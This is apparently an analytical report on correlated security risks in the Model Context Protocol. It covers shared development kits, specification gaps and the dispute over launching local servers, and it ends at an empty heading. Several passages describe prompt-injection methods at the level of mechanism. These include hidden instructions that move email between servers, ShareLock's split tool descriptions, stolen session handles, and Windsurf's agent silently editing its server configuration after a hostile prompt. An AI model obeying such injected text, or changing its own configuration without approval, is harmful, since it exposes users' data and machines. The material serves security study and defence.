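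The squares of these shares add up to 0.45, the same as for 2.2 equal families. If a specification flaw affects every compliant system, all the servers belong to one family and the index is 1.0. Using several languages therefore cuts the expected exposure by just over half, provided that each flaw stays within one language. The expected exposure would be 0.20 if flaws were equally likely in all five languages, and 0.55 if attackers always chose JavaScript.

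In October 2026, Tang and colleagues reported on a newer and larger set of 110,482 servers in the seven most common languages. Of these, 43.4 per cent were in Python, 32.7 per cent in TypeScript, 14.3 per cent in JavaScript, 3.8 per cent in Go, 2.6 per cent in Rust, 1.7 per cent in Java and 1.6 per cent in C#. Counting each language as a separate family gives an index of 0.32. But TypeScript is an extension of JavaScript, and programs in both languages draw on the same library catalogue and can use the same MCP kit. For a flaw in that kit, the two languages count as one family with 47 per cent of the servers, which raises the index to 0.41, or 2.4 equal-sized families.

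The seven languages cover 88.9 per cent of the projects that Tang and colleagues collected. If the rest count as other families, the index for the whole collection is about 0.33, equivalent to three equal-sized families. This is lower than the 0.45 in 2025, but the two studies used different catalogues and exclusion rules, so the difference may not reflect a real change.

Other counts from around 2025 differ on which language leads. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, found Python to be the most common in the catalogues they checked, while Guo and colleagues put JavaScript well ahead, probably because Li and Gao counted TypeScript separately and Guo and colleagues did not. Grouping TypeScript with JavaScript changes the ranking in *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026). Python leads there with 3,221 servers against 2,908 in TypeScript alone,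 but another 1,556 mix TypeScript with JavaScript, and these two groups together outnumber the Python servers.

In many cases, a shared programming language matters only as a sign that two programs contain the same library. Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, checked library use directly in hosts, the AI applications that connect to MCP servers. They searched GitHub for these applications, excluded those with fewer than ten stars, and had a language model read the code of the remaining 1,723. Of the 1,710 whose code gave a clear answer, 1,386 (81.1 per cent) used an official development kit and 324 (18.9 per cent) used a custom client.

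This share is probably somewhat high, because many of the search terms were names that occur in the official kits, which made applications with their own clients harder to find. It also combines kits for several languages. If all 1,386 applications used the same kit, the index would be 0.66, but they don't, so the true index must be lower. Applications with their own clients add almost nothing to the index, because each is effectively the only member of its family.

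The flaws in the official kits reach further than any others that *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined. Developers can avoid them by writing their own client, but Majeed and colleagues point out that such a client may depart from the specification. Other clients usually won't share its mistakes, though developers working separately can make the same ones.

The local transport, in which the host launches a server on the same machine, is more widely shared than any kit or language. Guo and colleagues found that 339 of 341 clients (99.4 per cent) supported it, while only 95 supported the current transport for remote servers. Elsewhere they give the local transport just 38.1 per cent, apparently because that count assigns each client to one main transport. The higher figure is a better measure of how far a flaw in the transport could reach, since a client may be exposed through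 a feature that it supports but seldom uses. The concentration index does not apply here because one client can belong to several transport families at once.

Servers also share libraries unrelated to MCP. Guo and colleagues warn that Java servers overwhelmingly use the Spring framework, so a flaw like SpringShell, which let attackers run their own code on Spring applications in 2022, could affect a large fraction of MCP servers. Their own figures make this unlikely, since only 126 of the 8,060 servers were in Java. Many servers in the two leading languages fetch web pages with axios (JavaScript) or requests (Python), and a serious flaw in either library could affect far more servers than one in Spring.

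Some of these common libraries also prevent flaws. Python servers often use pydantic, and TypeScript servers often use zod, to check that incoming data has the expected form. Guo and colleagues found fewer such checks in Go and Rust servers, whose developers more often have to write their own. In the variance formula, a good checking library lowers p and raises r. A single firm gains from the lower p, but an insurer also has to consider the rarer but larger losses, so the two may judge the exchange differently.

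Even an index of 1.0 for the specification applies only to systems that use MCP. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven AI agents, most of them for programming, found that eight supported MCP. The developers of Pi, one of the other three, reject MCP on principle and recommend ordinary command-line programs with written instructions. Agents that don't use MCP are not exposed to a flaw in the protocol, though they may still share a model with agents that do.

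### From shared code to actual break-ins

The language index is too high as an estimate of exposure to a typical library flaw, because two servers in the same language may use different kits, different versions of one kit, or none of the kit's faulty features. The index can also be too low. *Software Diversity for Improved Network Security* notes that different software products can have vulnerabilities in common, and a count of families treats such products as unrelated. For example, kits in two languages could contain the same mistake because one team had translated the other's code.

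Also, not every public code repository is a system in use. In *A Large-Scale Dataset of MCP Implementations on GitHub*, Toeppe, Barrak and Ksontini (2026) checked part of their collection by hand and judged 83 per cent of the entries correct. Some of the projects were tutorials, samples or templates. Majeed and colleagues examined the same collection and found that it listed an official development kit as if it were both a client and a server.

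Live servers are harder to count, partly because they come and go quickly. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, scanned the internet for MCP servers four times in July 2026. Of the 464 that responded on 21 July, 193 (41.6 per cent) did not respond three days later, though some may only have been offline temporarily. Padilla confirmed 640 servers over the month, while an outside estimate put the number of reachable servers at more than 21,000. The scans could not detect local servers, because those run on users' own machines.

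Counting repositories also leaves out most commercial products, whose code is private, and gives every project equal weight. A few listings account for most of the installations that AgentMarketIndex could measure, so the languages and kits behind them matter more than those behind thousands of others. An index weighted by use could be much higher or lower than 0.41, depending on how the most popular servers are built.

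Exposure is only the first step towards a break-in. Padilla's tests flagged server-side request forgery (SSRF) in 29 of 414 live servers, or 7 per cent, although all of them used the same protocol. Even a flaw in a shared kit affects fewer systems than the kit's share suggests. Suppose the JavaScript and TypeScript kit has a flaw, and all the servers in those languages, 47 per cent of the total, use it. If half of these run an affected version, a fifth of those have the faulty feature turned on, and attackers reach a tenth of those before the owners install a patch, they break into about five servers in every 1,000.

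Researchers therefore cannot estimate r in the variance formula from the shares measured so far. They would need records of which systems attackers compromised and when, over a period long enough to include some bad years. One way to collect these records is with a honeynet like the one Böhme and Kataria used. Researchers could run decoy MCP servers built with different kits and in different languages, and count how often the same attack succeeds against several at once.

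## Weaknesses in the specification itself

Some specification flaws are missing protections, which leave a system exposed even if its developer implements every rule. Others are protections that the specification describes but makes optional. *AgentRFC* (2026), a framework for testing agent protocols, distinguishes these cases by labelling each security property by whether the specification requires it, only recommends it, or does neither.

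In *Breaking the Protocol*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) argue that MCP clients cannot verify what servers claim about themselves, that text a server sends to the host's model is not labelled with its origin, and that nothing separates one server's output from another's once both are in the model's context. They give the version they studied as "v1.0, December 2024", but MCP identifies its revisions by date, and none is dated December 2024. They probably mean the revision of 5 November 2024.

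### Claims that servers make about themselves

An MCP server tells the client which features, called capabilities, it supports. Maloyan and Namiot object that the client has no authority against which to check this list. In their example, a server declares only that it offers documents to read, but later asks the host's model to write text for it, a feature called sampling. The example doesn't fit the rules, because under Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* (2024), part of the first public revision, the client declares support for sampling and the server doesn't have to declare anything.

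A client's only source of information about a server and its tools is the server itself. A tool described as looking up train times may also copy the traveller's details to a stranger, and every host that connects to the server receives the same false description. It is also easy to get a hostile server onto people's machines. Maloyan and Namiot read 127 installation guides for MCP servers and found that 73 per cent had users run code straight from a GitHub address without checking that nobody had tampered with it.

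Later revisions have not changed this. Servers should now identify themselves in every reply, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), which lists the differences between the November 2025 and July 2026 revisions. But each server supplies its own identity, and none of the listed changes lets a client verify it. Maloyan and Namiot propose signed certificates to fix this.

### Server text with the user's label

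Sampling lets a server use the host's model. Suppose a travel server has to condense 200 hotel reviews. Instead of paying for its own model access, it sends the reviews and an instruction to the client, which passes them to the model and returns the summary. Each message in the request has a role that labels who wrote it, and the example in the 2024 specification gives the server's text the role "user". The model therefore receives third-party text in the same form as text the user typed.

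The host knows where the request came from, because each client handles only one server, so it could label the text or warn the user. The 2024 rules recommended that a person be able to refuse sampling requests and to read and edit the prompt, but they required neither, so a user's protection depends on how careful the host's developers were. Maloyan and Namiot found that none of the three hosts they examined (Claude Desktop, Cursor and Continue) visibly distinguished a server's messages from the user's. They concede that the hosts could be blamed for this, but answer that the specification permits it.

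The 2025 revisions left that arrangement in place. A copy of the March 2025 specification published by Glama (2025), a directory of MCP servers, requires users to explicitly approve sampling requests but includes the caveat that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". The November 2025 revision still only recommended human review. According to Model Context Protocol, it also expanded sampling by letting a server supply tools for the model to use while it answers.

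The project then restricted when servers can request sampling. Model Context Protocol's *2260 Require Server requests to be associated with Client requests*, a proposal that is now final, allows this only while the server is handling a request from the client. The client then knows what the answer is for and can better judge whether to help. Few developers had to change their code. A GitHub search found that only a project belonging to the proposal's author broke the new rule.

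In July 2026 the restriction became part of the message format. A server can now request sampling, or any other input, only in reply to a call from the client. A hostile server must therefore wait until the model uses one of its tools, but it can still choose what to write, and none of the listed changes requires the host to label the text as the server's.

The same revision deprecated sampling, which solves the problem more thoroughly but slowly. According to Model Context Protocol, new software should not adopt sampling, but the feature will keep working for at least twelve months. The project advises servers to contact a model provider directly instead. The server's prompt would then go to the server's own model account, where it could not be mistaken for a message from the host's user.

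### One context for all servers

Under the original design principles of the Model Context Protocol specification, a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers, and the host is responsible for enforcing this. Maloyan and Namiot therefore overstate the weakness when they write that the specification defines no isolation between servers. However, the specification has no rule for the model's context, where information can pass from one server to another without either server breaking the principle.

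Suppose a host connects to a weather server and to a company's email server. The weather server returns a forecast that contains a hidden instruction to look up recent emails and mention them in the next weather request. If the model complies, the host sends a call to the email server and adds the result to the model's context. The host then sends the weather server another call, which contains the emails. The two servers never communicate directly, and every message obeys the protocol.

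A host could block the last call, but the protocol gives it no record of which server's output led the model to make that call, and many legitimate tasks require moving information between servers. A later draft of the Model Context Protocol specification repeats the isolation principle but still leaves enforcement to the host.

Sampling used to give servers a more direct way around the boundary, because a server could ask the client to add context from all connected servers to its prompt. The project began to discourage this option in November 2025 and formally deprecated it in July 2026.

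*MCPXKIT* (2025), a toolkit for testing attacks on MCP, also traces chains of attacks to the lack of isolation in the shared context. In one scenario, the context contains a malicious tool for adding numbers. When the agent writes a subtraction tool, it may copy the malicious behaviour into the new code without being asked. A weakness can therefore pass from one tool to another even if they share no library.

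*ShareLock* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) spreads a single attack over several tool descriptions. It splits a malicious instruction into pieces using Shamir's threshold scheme, a cryptographic method in which the pieces reveal nothing about the secret until enough of them are combined. Each description looks harmless to a reviewer, and the attack can still work if a few pieces are removed. A later server update adds the trigger that makes the model combine the pieces. In tests with mainstream models on two MCP clients, the attack succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time on average.

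ShareLock depends on the host placing all the tool descriptions in one context. If the pieces of the instruction came from different servers, a reviewer who checked one server at a time could not find it, but separating the descriptions by server would stop the model from assembling it. That separation would not help if one server supplied all the pieces.

A2A also lacks some protections. *A2ABreak* (2026) models the protocol's rules as 37 states and 76 transitions and identifies eleven vulnerabilities. The two most severe are the loss of the original requester's identity when a task passes through several agents and the injection of one client's text into another client's context. The researchers are working with A2A's steering committee on changes to the specification.

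### The comparison with direct tool calls

Maloyan and Namiot measured the protocol's own effect by running 847 attack scenarios against agents that used MCP and against agents that called the same tools directly. They adapted 710 scenarios from InjecAgent and AgentDojo, two existing collections of prompt-injection tests, and wrote 137 new ones for sampling and for attacks across servers. Four of their five servers handled files, code repositories, databases and Slack messages, and they built the fifth to test unusual cases in the protocol. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. Both groups of agents received the same malicious texts and the same style of prompt, and the researchers slowed the direct calls to match MCP's delays.

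| Type of attack | Success with direct calls | Success with MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction hidden in a document | 31.2% | 47.8% |
| Manipulated tool result | 28.4% | 52.1% |
| Spread from one server to another | 19.7% | 61.3% |
| Sampling request | no equivalent | 67.2% |
| Overall | 26.4% | 52.8% |

Overall, attacks succeeded twice as often with MCP as with direct calls, and three times as often when they had to cross from one server to another. Sampling attacks have no counterpart among direct calls, but they do not explain the doubling. For the other three types, the simple average success rate was 26.4 per cent with direct calls and 53.7 per cent with MCP. With one hostile server, the success rate rose from 58.4 per cent when the host had two servers to 78.3 per cent when it had five.

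It is less clear why MCP made such a difference. A model reads only the text that the host extracts from MCP messages. If that text is the same in both arrangements, the protocol should hardly matter, yet success rose by 16.6 percentage points for documents and 23.7 for tool results. The missing boundary doesn't fully explain the cross-server result either, because an agent that calls two services directly will normally also put both results into one context. Perhaps the MCP host presented the text to the model differently, and a different host might have produced a smaller gap or none. Running the same scenarios through several hosts would help settle this.

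The success rates are also out of date, since all three models come from 2024. Sampling attacks succeeded 58.3 per cent of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 72.1 per cent against Llama, so a company that switched from one to the other would have changed its exposure but remained vulnerable. The experiment measured something close to p in the variance formula, the chance that an attack on one agent succeeds, but not r, the tendency of different companies' agents to fail together.

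### Protections that the July 2026 revision moved

Under the July revision, clients must now store their credentials separately for each authorisation server that issued them, and must not use them with any other. The revision also lets tools describe their inputs in the full JSON Schema language. A schema can refer to another one at a web address, which could lead to request forgery, and it can combine conditions in ways that take a long time to check. The revision therefore sets rules for following references and limits the resources that such combinations may use.

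Other changes leave each developer to provide a protection that used to be part of the protocol. Earlier versions could identify a session by a code in the header of the web request, where the model did not see it. The July revision removed sessions, so a server that needs to remember something between calls now issues a handle, an identifying string that the model sees and sends back as an argument. The project considers this visibility an advantage because the model can carry the handle from one tool to the next.

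Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, objects that anyone who can read or insert text in the conversation can steal or plant a handle. Since all of a host's servers contribute to one context, a hostile server could use prompt injection to obtain a handle that another server had issued. Kale, who builds enterprise agents, bases this argument on the design and reports no thefts.

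A stolen handle is useless to a thief if the server checks on every request that the handle belongs to the logged-in user. Kale recommends this check, but each server's developers have to write it themselves, so many of them could leave it out.

### Optional rules

*Compatibility at a Cost* (Yang, Bai and Lu, 2026) counts 275 clauses in the June 2025 revision of MCP. Only 59, or 21.5 per cent, are unconditional requirements. Another 78 are requirements that apply in particular circumstances, such as when a server uses the web transport, and the remaining 138 are recommendations or permissions. MCP needs some of this freedom because agents differ so much. For example, a server whose tools never change does not need a rule about announcing changes.

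Yang and colleagues then examined the official development kits for ten languages. Their software reduced each kit to a list of actions and the conditions that trigger them, and a language model read the relevant code and judged whether the kit implemented each clause. It found 1,270 omissions among the 2,750 pairs of clause and kit, or 46 per cent. The Go kit had the fewest, with 80, and the PHP kit had the most, with 202 or 211 (the paper gives both figures).

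The kits omitted 275 of the 590 unconditional pairs (47 per cent) and 995 of the 2,160 others (46 per cent). These counts don't support the researchers' view that the omissions are mainly due to the optional wording. One reason for the omissions may be that some clauses address the developers of the host application, and a library cannot carry those out.

If a kit omits an unconditional requirement of the specification, its users can cite the breach and ask for a fix, but nobody is obliged to add a missing recommendation.

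### The notice of a changed tool list

A server may change its tools after a user has read what they do and approved the server. Under the June 2025 rules, a server that has declared support for change notices *should* send one to the client when its tool list changes. The TypeScript kit did this automatically. The Python kit had a function for sending the notice, but its function for adding a tool never called it, so a server that relied on the kit would not announce the change.

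Yang and colleagues describe how an attacker could exploit this. A hostile server built with the Python kit adds an instruction to a tool's description, and the model reads it without the user being told of the change. MCP's security team acknowledged the report and agreed that servers should declare such changes as a best practice.

The example is weaker than it looks, because whoever runs a hostile server controls its code and can suppress the automatic notice in any language. The notice helps mainly when the server's operator is honest and somebody else has altered the tools through the kit's normal functions. Even then, it contains no warning and only prompts the client to download the list again. Unless the host shows the user what changed, the model just receives the altered description sooner.

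Some hosts have also ignored the notice. According to *MCP*, a post on the user forum of the code editor Cursor, both Cursor and Claude Code received a notice but did not make the new tool available until the session restarted.

The two kits still differ. In the current TypeScript kit, described in Model Context Protocol's *Notifications*, any change made through the kit's registration functions triggers a notice. In the Python kit, described in Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions*, the developer adds a line of code to publish the notice. But the July 2026 revision has narrowed the difference in practice. Notices now reach only clients that have subscribed to them, and a TypeScript server that uses the kit's standard web handler must also publish them explicitly. Servers must also state how long a client may rely on its copy of the tool list, which gives clients that miss a notice another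 reason to check for changes.

### How many omissions an attacker could use

Yang and colleagues classify 1,265 of the 1,270 omissions as exploitable. A language model also made this judgement, by considering whether each omission would let an attacker control a message's content or timing. Nearly every rule about messages governs one or the other, so the test excludes almost nothing.

Two of the published cases show how much the category covers. The Python kit provided no way to limit how often one side could ping the other (send a short message to check that it is still there). The Python client also checked only that a login token existed and had not expired, so it could send a token meant for one server to another. The kit's maintainers gave the ping problem a low priority and the token problem the highest. The token problem breaks a requirement rather than a recommendation. The July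 2026 revision removed pings.

The researchers reported 26 omissions and maintainers acknowledged 20, but this does not strongly support the larger number. Twenty of the 26 reports concerned the Python kit, and the paper describes the reports both as a random sample and as a small set that the researchers wrote by hand. The researchers left any method of attack out of the 23 public reports, so when maintainers acknowledged 17 of those, they were confirming a missing feature, not a security hole. The other three reports went to MCP's private security channel, and the team there confirmed all of them.

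The paper reports how accurately the software identified missing clauses, but no comparable check of the exploitability judgements. For each kit, experts checked 20 clauses that the software had flagged as missing and 20 that it had not. Of the 200 flagged clauses, 172 (86 per cent) were real omissions, as were 27 of the 200 unflagged ones. The software was least reliable on Python, where 7 of the 20 flagged clauses were false alarms. The raw counts were 93 omissions in the Python kit and 82 in the TypeScript kit, but correcting for both kinds of error reverses the order, giving about 70 and 90. Samples of 20 are too small to show which kit is better.

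*MCPGuard* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to be cautious about a model's reading of code. The researchers had a model look for breaches of MCP's behavioural rules in the Python and TypeScript kits, then examined the surrounding code and, where possible, tested each suspected breach on the running software. They confirmed only 5 of 39. In one false alarm, the model flagged a function that accepted requests before the opening handshake was complete, but another layer of the kit already rejected those requests. The study looked for broken requirements in later versions of the kits, so its confirmation rate can't be used directly to correct the 1,270.

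### Whether the kits omit the same rules

Switching kits protects a company from an omission only if the new kit includes the missing clause, so switching helps less when different kits omit the same clauses.

Yang and colleagues report how many clauses each kit omits, but not how many omissions the kits share. Python omits 93 of the 275 clauses and TypeScript omits 82, so they could share anywhere from none to 82. If the two sets of omissions were unrelated, about 28 clauses would be missing from both kits (93 × 82 ÷ 275). The least complete kits must share some omissions. PHP lacks at least 202 clauses and Swift lacks 170, so at least 97 must be missing from both.

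Sun and colleagues compared the Python and TypeScript kits with the November 2025 revision and confirmed 13 gaps in Python and 19 in TypeScript, 7 of them common to both. Most of the gaps concern the form of the data, for example a field that should hold a valid web address but accepts any text. The specification has 254 constraints of this kind, and the confirmed gaps involve 11 of them in Python and 16 in TypeScript, with 5 in common.

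These counts allow a rough estimate of the correlation. The TypeScript kit lacks 5 of the 11 checks that the Python kit lacks (45 per cent), but only 11 of the 243 for which no gap has been found in Python (about 5 per cent). A gap is therefore roughly ten times as likely in one kit when the other has the same gap, although the numbers are small and a few more discoveries could change the ratio considerably.

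Sun and colleagues suggest that part of the overlap arises because both teams had difficulty turning the specification's richer data types into checks that run on every message. A third team might well have trouble with the same fields. The gaps that don't overlap mostly reflect the tools each team used. The Python kit has a ready-made type for web addresses and applies it to many fields that the TypeScript kit treats as plain text, while the TypeScript kit enforces numerical limits that the Python kit does not. A company that switched kits would exchange some gaps for others. The project's own conformance tests would not have helped it choose, since both kits passed all 42 applicable checks.

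Sun and colleagues tested whether the gaps reach working systems by sending malformed data to 32 public TypeScript servers from companies including Adobe, Google and Microsoft. All 32 accepted two invalid web addresses in the opening handshake. This does not mean that anyone could have broken into those servers, because an invalid address does no harm until a program displays or opens it. The study also had no comparison group of servers written without the kit. The researchers then put a malformed identifier into a request to read a resource, which a server has to act on. Of the 21 servers that supported such requests, 15 rejected it, five looked for the resource and failed to find it, and one accepted it.

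## A shared development kit and the dispute over starting local servers

Some of the gaps described so far arose because a development kit left out part of the specification. On 15 April 2026, the security company OX Security published a case in which the kits worked as their developers intended. To start a local server, an official kit runs whatever program the configuration names. Several applications let outsiders change that configuration, so outsiders could run programs of their choice on other people's machines. Anthropic agrees that the kits work this way but leaves it to application developers to prevent the harm.

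### From a configuration field to a running program

A host launches each of its local servers. In the official Python kit, the application supplies the name of the program to run and its arguments (text that tells the program what to do). The kit passes both to the operating system, which starts the program with the host's access to files and credentials. Cantina, a security firm, quotes code showing that the TypeScript kit works the same way.

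Neither kit checks that the program is an MCP server before starting it. Such a check would be difficult, because a client normally finds out by exchanging messages with the program, which must be running to reply. If no valid reply comes, the kit reports an error, but by then the program may have deleted files or copied passwords. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* gives its examples in Python and reports the same behaviour in the official kits for other languages.

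According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector*, the researchers began by examining GPT Researcher, an open-source research agent that let users add a local MCP server by typing in the command to start it. The machine ran any command a user entered, even when no server started. GPT Researcher connects to MCP through an adapter from LangChain, a popular framework for building agents, so the researchers first suspected the adapter. They then found that the adapter was passing the command on to the official kit.

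The adapter code quoted by Cantina checks that a command and its arguments are present but does not check their contents. Many other frameworks depend on the official kits. CSO Online's *RCE by design* (2026) lists FastMCP, Microsoft's agent framework and NVIDIA's agent toolkit among them.

An outsider can exploit this only if the application takes the command from somewhere the outsider can reach, such as a public settings page, a web request or a file that an AI agent can edit, rather than from source code written by the application's developer. The kit receives the same text in either case, so it cannot distinguish between them.

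### What LangFlow, Letta and Windsurf added

LangFlow, an open-source tool owned by IBM, lets people assemble AI workflows on a web page. Its settings include a form for adding MCP servers, and a local server added there runs on the machine that hosts LangFlow. This is reasonable on a user's own computer, where LangFlow was meant to run, because the user can already run any program there. But the OX Security researchers found more than 915 copies open to the internet. LangFlow also gave anyone who requested it a session token, which normally shows that a visitor has logged in. A stranger could therefore use the form to take over the machine.

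Letta runs agents with long-term memory for customers who log in to its website. Its developers had removed the option to use local MCP servers from the site, leaving only remote ones, which do not require Letta to start any program. But the software behind the site still accepted requests for local servers, and the researchers used such a request to run commands on Letta's production machines. An attacker would have needed an account. DocsGPT, another agent platform, had the same flaw.

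Windsurf is a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and its users have good reason to start local servers. The agent could edit the file that lists those servers, so an attacker could use prompt injection to add an entry. In the demonstration, the victim copied an innocent-looking prompt from a hostile website. Windsurf's agent then added an entry to the file without showing the victim, and the editor immediately ran the program named in that entry.

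OX Security calls this a zero-click attack, which is accurate only in that the victim never had to approve the change. Cursor, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot all asked for at least one approval, so by their makers' standards they had no vulnerability. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* objects that a user who sees only a request to edit a file may not realise that accepting it will run a program.

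All three products inherited the ability to start any program, but each added a different weakness. LangFlow's login did not keep anyone out, Letta added a hidden option that still worked, and Windsurf's agent could edit its own configuration without permission. The products therefore need different repairs. Fixing the login would protect LangFlow from strangers, but it would not help Letta, where the attacker is a customer who has logged in properly.

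The differences also made the attacks harder to reuse. With Heartbleed, the same malformed message worked on every vulnerable copy of OpenSSL, but the researchers had to study how each platform handled MCP before they could run a command on it. An attacker could not have used the same message against LangFlow, Letta and Windsurf, although one method might have worked on many of the exposed LangFlow copies.

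Still, anyone who has found the flaw in one application knows what to look for in others. The Hacker News lists five earlier reports of the same basic problem, in products including Cursor, the chat application LibreChat and MCP Inspector, a tool for testing servers. Different researchers had reported each as a separate flaw, but together they show a correlated vulnerability, in which unrelated teams made the same mistake around the same shared function.

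### What the figures count

The best-supported figures describe the researchers' own work. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* reports more than 30 disclosures to software makers, at least ten entries in the CVE catalogue of known flaws, and commands run on six live services. These figures come from the researchers' own testing, so they show that break-ins were possible but not how often attackers carried them out.

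The number of CVEs depends on the list. The table in that article has ten entries but gives Bisheng and Jaaz, two separate products, the same number. In OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory*, Jaaz has its own number and the list also includes Flowise and LangBot, which brings the total to twelve. Neither LangFlow nor Letta has a CVE for this problem, so the total leaves out two of the clearest cases. It also doesn't reflect how many people use each product.

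According to VentureBeat, the researchers extrapolated the figure of up to 200,000 vulnerable instances from 7,000 servers they found on public internet addresses with the local transport active. Such a server is vulnerable only if an attacker can choose the program the transport starts, and a count of active transports cannot show how often that is possible.

Reporters sometimes presented the estimate as a count. The same VentureBeat article explains the extrapolation but concludes that the researchers "documented" 200,000 servers. *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, on bdtechtalks, describes more than 200,000 servers as public, although the scan found 7,000.

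The 150 million figure, like the other download figures for MCP, counts downloads rather than systems, and many programs built with the kits never start a local server. In *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory*, Smimite examines one such program, the MCP server for the security and compliance software CISO Assistant. It offers tools to a host but never launches another server, so it has no field for an attacker to fill in. Its developers use the official Python kit, so their downloads are included in the total, which makes them appear exposed.

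### The case for a safe default in the kits

OX Security argues that the kits should refuse to run arbitrary commands unless a developer deliberately allows it. It proposed that developers list the permitted commands in advance and let users choose only from that list. Alternatively, the kit could require a setting whose name warns that the function will run any command and that outsiders' input needs checking. Moshe Siman Tov Bustan, who leads the research team, told bdtechtalks that such a setting would keep the protocol just as useful, since developers could still turn the function on.

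The main argument for changing the kits is that there are few kits and very many applications. The researchers told ITPro that "developers are not security engineers" and that tens of thousands of them could not each be expected to discover the danger. Coding assistants may make this worse. Bustan argues that developers who rely on an assistant won't question the function if the assistant uses it without a warning.

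CSO Online reports that few developers had tried to filter the commands, and that the researchers got past the filters of those who had. Flowise and Upsonic, two tools for building agents, tried to address the risk by restricting users to a short list of programs, but both remained vulnerable because some of the permitted programs could run other programs.

Carter Rees, an AI executive quoted by VentureBeat, argues in terms similar to those of the monoculture debate. He says that when the same failure appears in so many independent applications, it is no longer just a developer's mistake. A dozen vulnerable products suggest a common cause, and here the teams shared a function that runs any program it receives and gives no warning.

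### The case for leaving the check to applications

Anthropic and LangChain both told the researchers that the behaviour was "expected", and the makers of FastMCP also left input checking to application developers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Systemic Flaw in MCP Protocol Could Expose 150 Million Downloads* quotes OX Security's account of a fuller reply, in which Anthropic called the design a secure default and said developers were responsible for checking the input. Anthropic issued no public statement, so this account of its reply comes from the other side of the dispute.

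ITPro prints another reply attributed to Anthropic, which rejects the report because there must be "explicit user permission for the file change". This makes sense for a code editor, where an agent asks before editing the configuration. It doesn't address the complaint about the kits, which start programs without asking for permission.

Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* gives the project's reasons more fully. A client starts a local server on its own machine, and the two may run with equal privileges. A malicious server can already do whatever those privileges allow once it runs, and a malicious client already controls the server it started. The kit therefore does not try to protect either from the other, and the maintainers warn that the local transport "is not a sandbox", meaning it does not confine the program it starts. They treat reports that one can only crash or slow the other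 as ordinary bugs.

This reasoning is sound for the two programs it describes, but in LangFlow the attacker was a third party. The client was not malicious, and the harmful program ran only because the attacker had told the client to start it. The published summary of the policy does not discuss a third party who chooses the program. It does treat injection flaws in the kits as vulnerabilities, so it is arguable whether this case counts as one.

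The project had also set rules for clients before OX Security published. As Cantina explains, a client that offers one-click installation of local servers must show the exact command, identify it as potentially dangerous and get the user's explicit approval. Notes from a maintainers' meeting on 31 March, two weeks before publication, described the local transport as "arbitrary local binary execution". The maintainers knew what the function could do and had chosen to address it by requiring user consent.

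Asking for approval works when the person who clicks "approve" owns the machine. In the Windsurf case, an approval step would have given the victim a chance to stop the attack. It wouldn't help on an exposed copy of LangFlow, because the attacker is the one filling in the form and would approve anything.

VentureBeat reconstructs two further arguments for Anthropic's position. The first is that anyone who can edit the configuration has, by definition, permission to run programs on the machine. This is usually true of a file on a personal laptop, but Letta never meant to give its customers that permission. The second is that restrictions would either stop the transport from working or move the danger elsewhere. If the kit accepted only certain programs, an attacker could try to use one of them to do the damage, as happened with Flowise and Upsonic.

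Smimite reaches a similar conclusion from the list of affected products. All the products are hosts or other programs that launch servers, and an outsider could influence what each one launches. He therefore blames the hosts for trusting outside configuration and thinks it "a little generous" to call this the core of MCP. He also notes that the official Python kit is missing from the list, but this evidence is weak because he refers to the kit's module for building servers, and the code that launches them is in the client module. His main point still holds, since that code does no harm until a host lets an outsider choose the program.

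Hirschberg (2026), the technology chief of the security firm ARMO, adds in *If “stdio” is a Vulnerability, So Is “git clone”* that programmers have used files like this for years. Jupyter, a tool widely used in data science, has started programs named in a configuration file since about 2015. Git, which tracks changes to code, runs scripts from a particular folder, and npm, which installs JavaScript libraries, can run commands listed in a package. Hirschberg argues that all of these would be critical flaws by OX Security's definition.

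He prefers to compare how each tool handles permission. He ranks direnv, which loads settings when a user enters a folder, as the strictest. It requires approval, and requires it again if the file changes. He ranks MCP in the middle because Claude Desktop and Cursor require approval for each server and a restart. Some Docker and development-container files run commands without approval.

The comparison is strongest for software on a developer's own machine and is of little use for LangFlow and Letta, where the configuration arrived over the internet. The ranking also doesn't describe MCP itself, because each host designs its own approval step, and Windsurf skipped it. Hirschberg also concedes that AI agents have changed the problem. The older tools relied on a person looking at a configuration file before anything ran it. An agent can now write the file after reading a hostile web page, and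 this affects Jupyter, Git and npm as well as MCP.

### Would a safe default have prevented the attacks?

The two sides agree on what the code does, and neither disputes that an application becomes vulnerable when it lets outsiders choose the program it starts. They disagree about whether OX Security's remedy would work. OX Security says one change to the kits would have instantly protected every project built on them, a claim that can be checked against the three products.

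Letta would probably have gained the most from a kit that refused to start local servers by default. Its hosted service had no need to start them, so the refusal could have blocked the researchers' request. But Letta also publishes software that customers run on their own machines, where local servers are useful. If its developers had turned the function on for those customers and used the same code in the hosted service, the attack would still have worked.

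LangFlow's developers offered local servers on purpose, so they would have had to turn the function on. A setting with an alarming name might have led them to reconsider who could reach the form, but it would not have blocked anyone. Windsurf would have needed the function too. Its fault was letting the agent edit the file unsupervised.

A more general weakness of a warning setting is that every application using the function properly would have to turn the setting on, because the function exists only to start programs. Developers would soon copy it from example code without thinking, and coding assistants would include it automatically. A framework such as LangChain's adapter might set it for the developer, who would then never see the warning.

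A fixed list of approved servers would do more, because it separates what the developer wrote from what a user typed. A visitor to LangFlow could then select a server but not define a new one, so LangFlow would lose a feature that some of its users want. The list must name complete commands, because a list of program names would leave the gap found in Flowise and Upsonic. The list would protect Windsurf only if the agent could not edit it.

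These changes would also have taken time, because applications would have had to adopt the new version of the kit. Those that start local servers would have stopped working until their developers updated the code. The claim that one change would protect everyone is therefore too strong. The three cases suggest that a default would prevent some accidents, such as an option left on by mistake, and make deliberate but careless choices easier for reviewers to find.

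### Who should bear the cost

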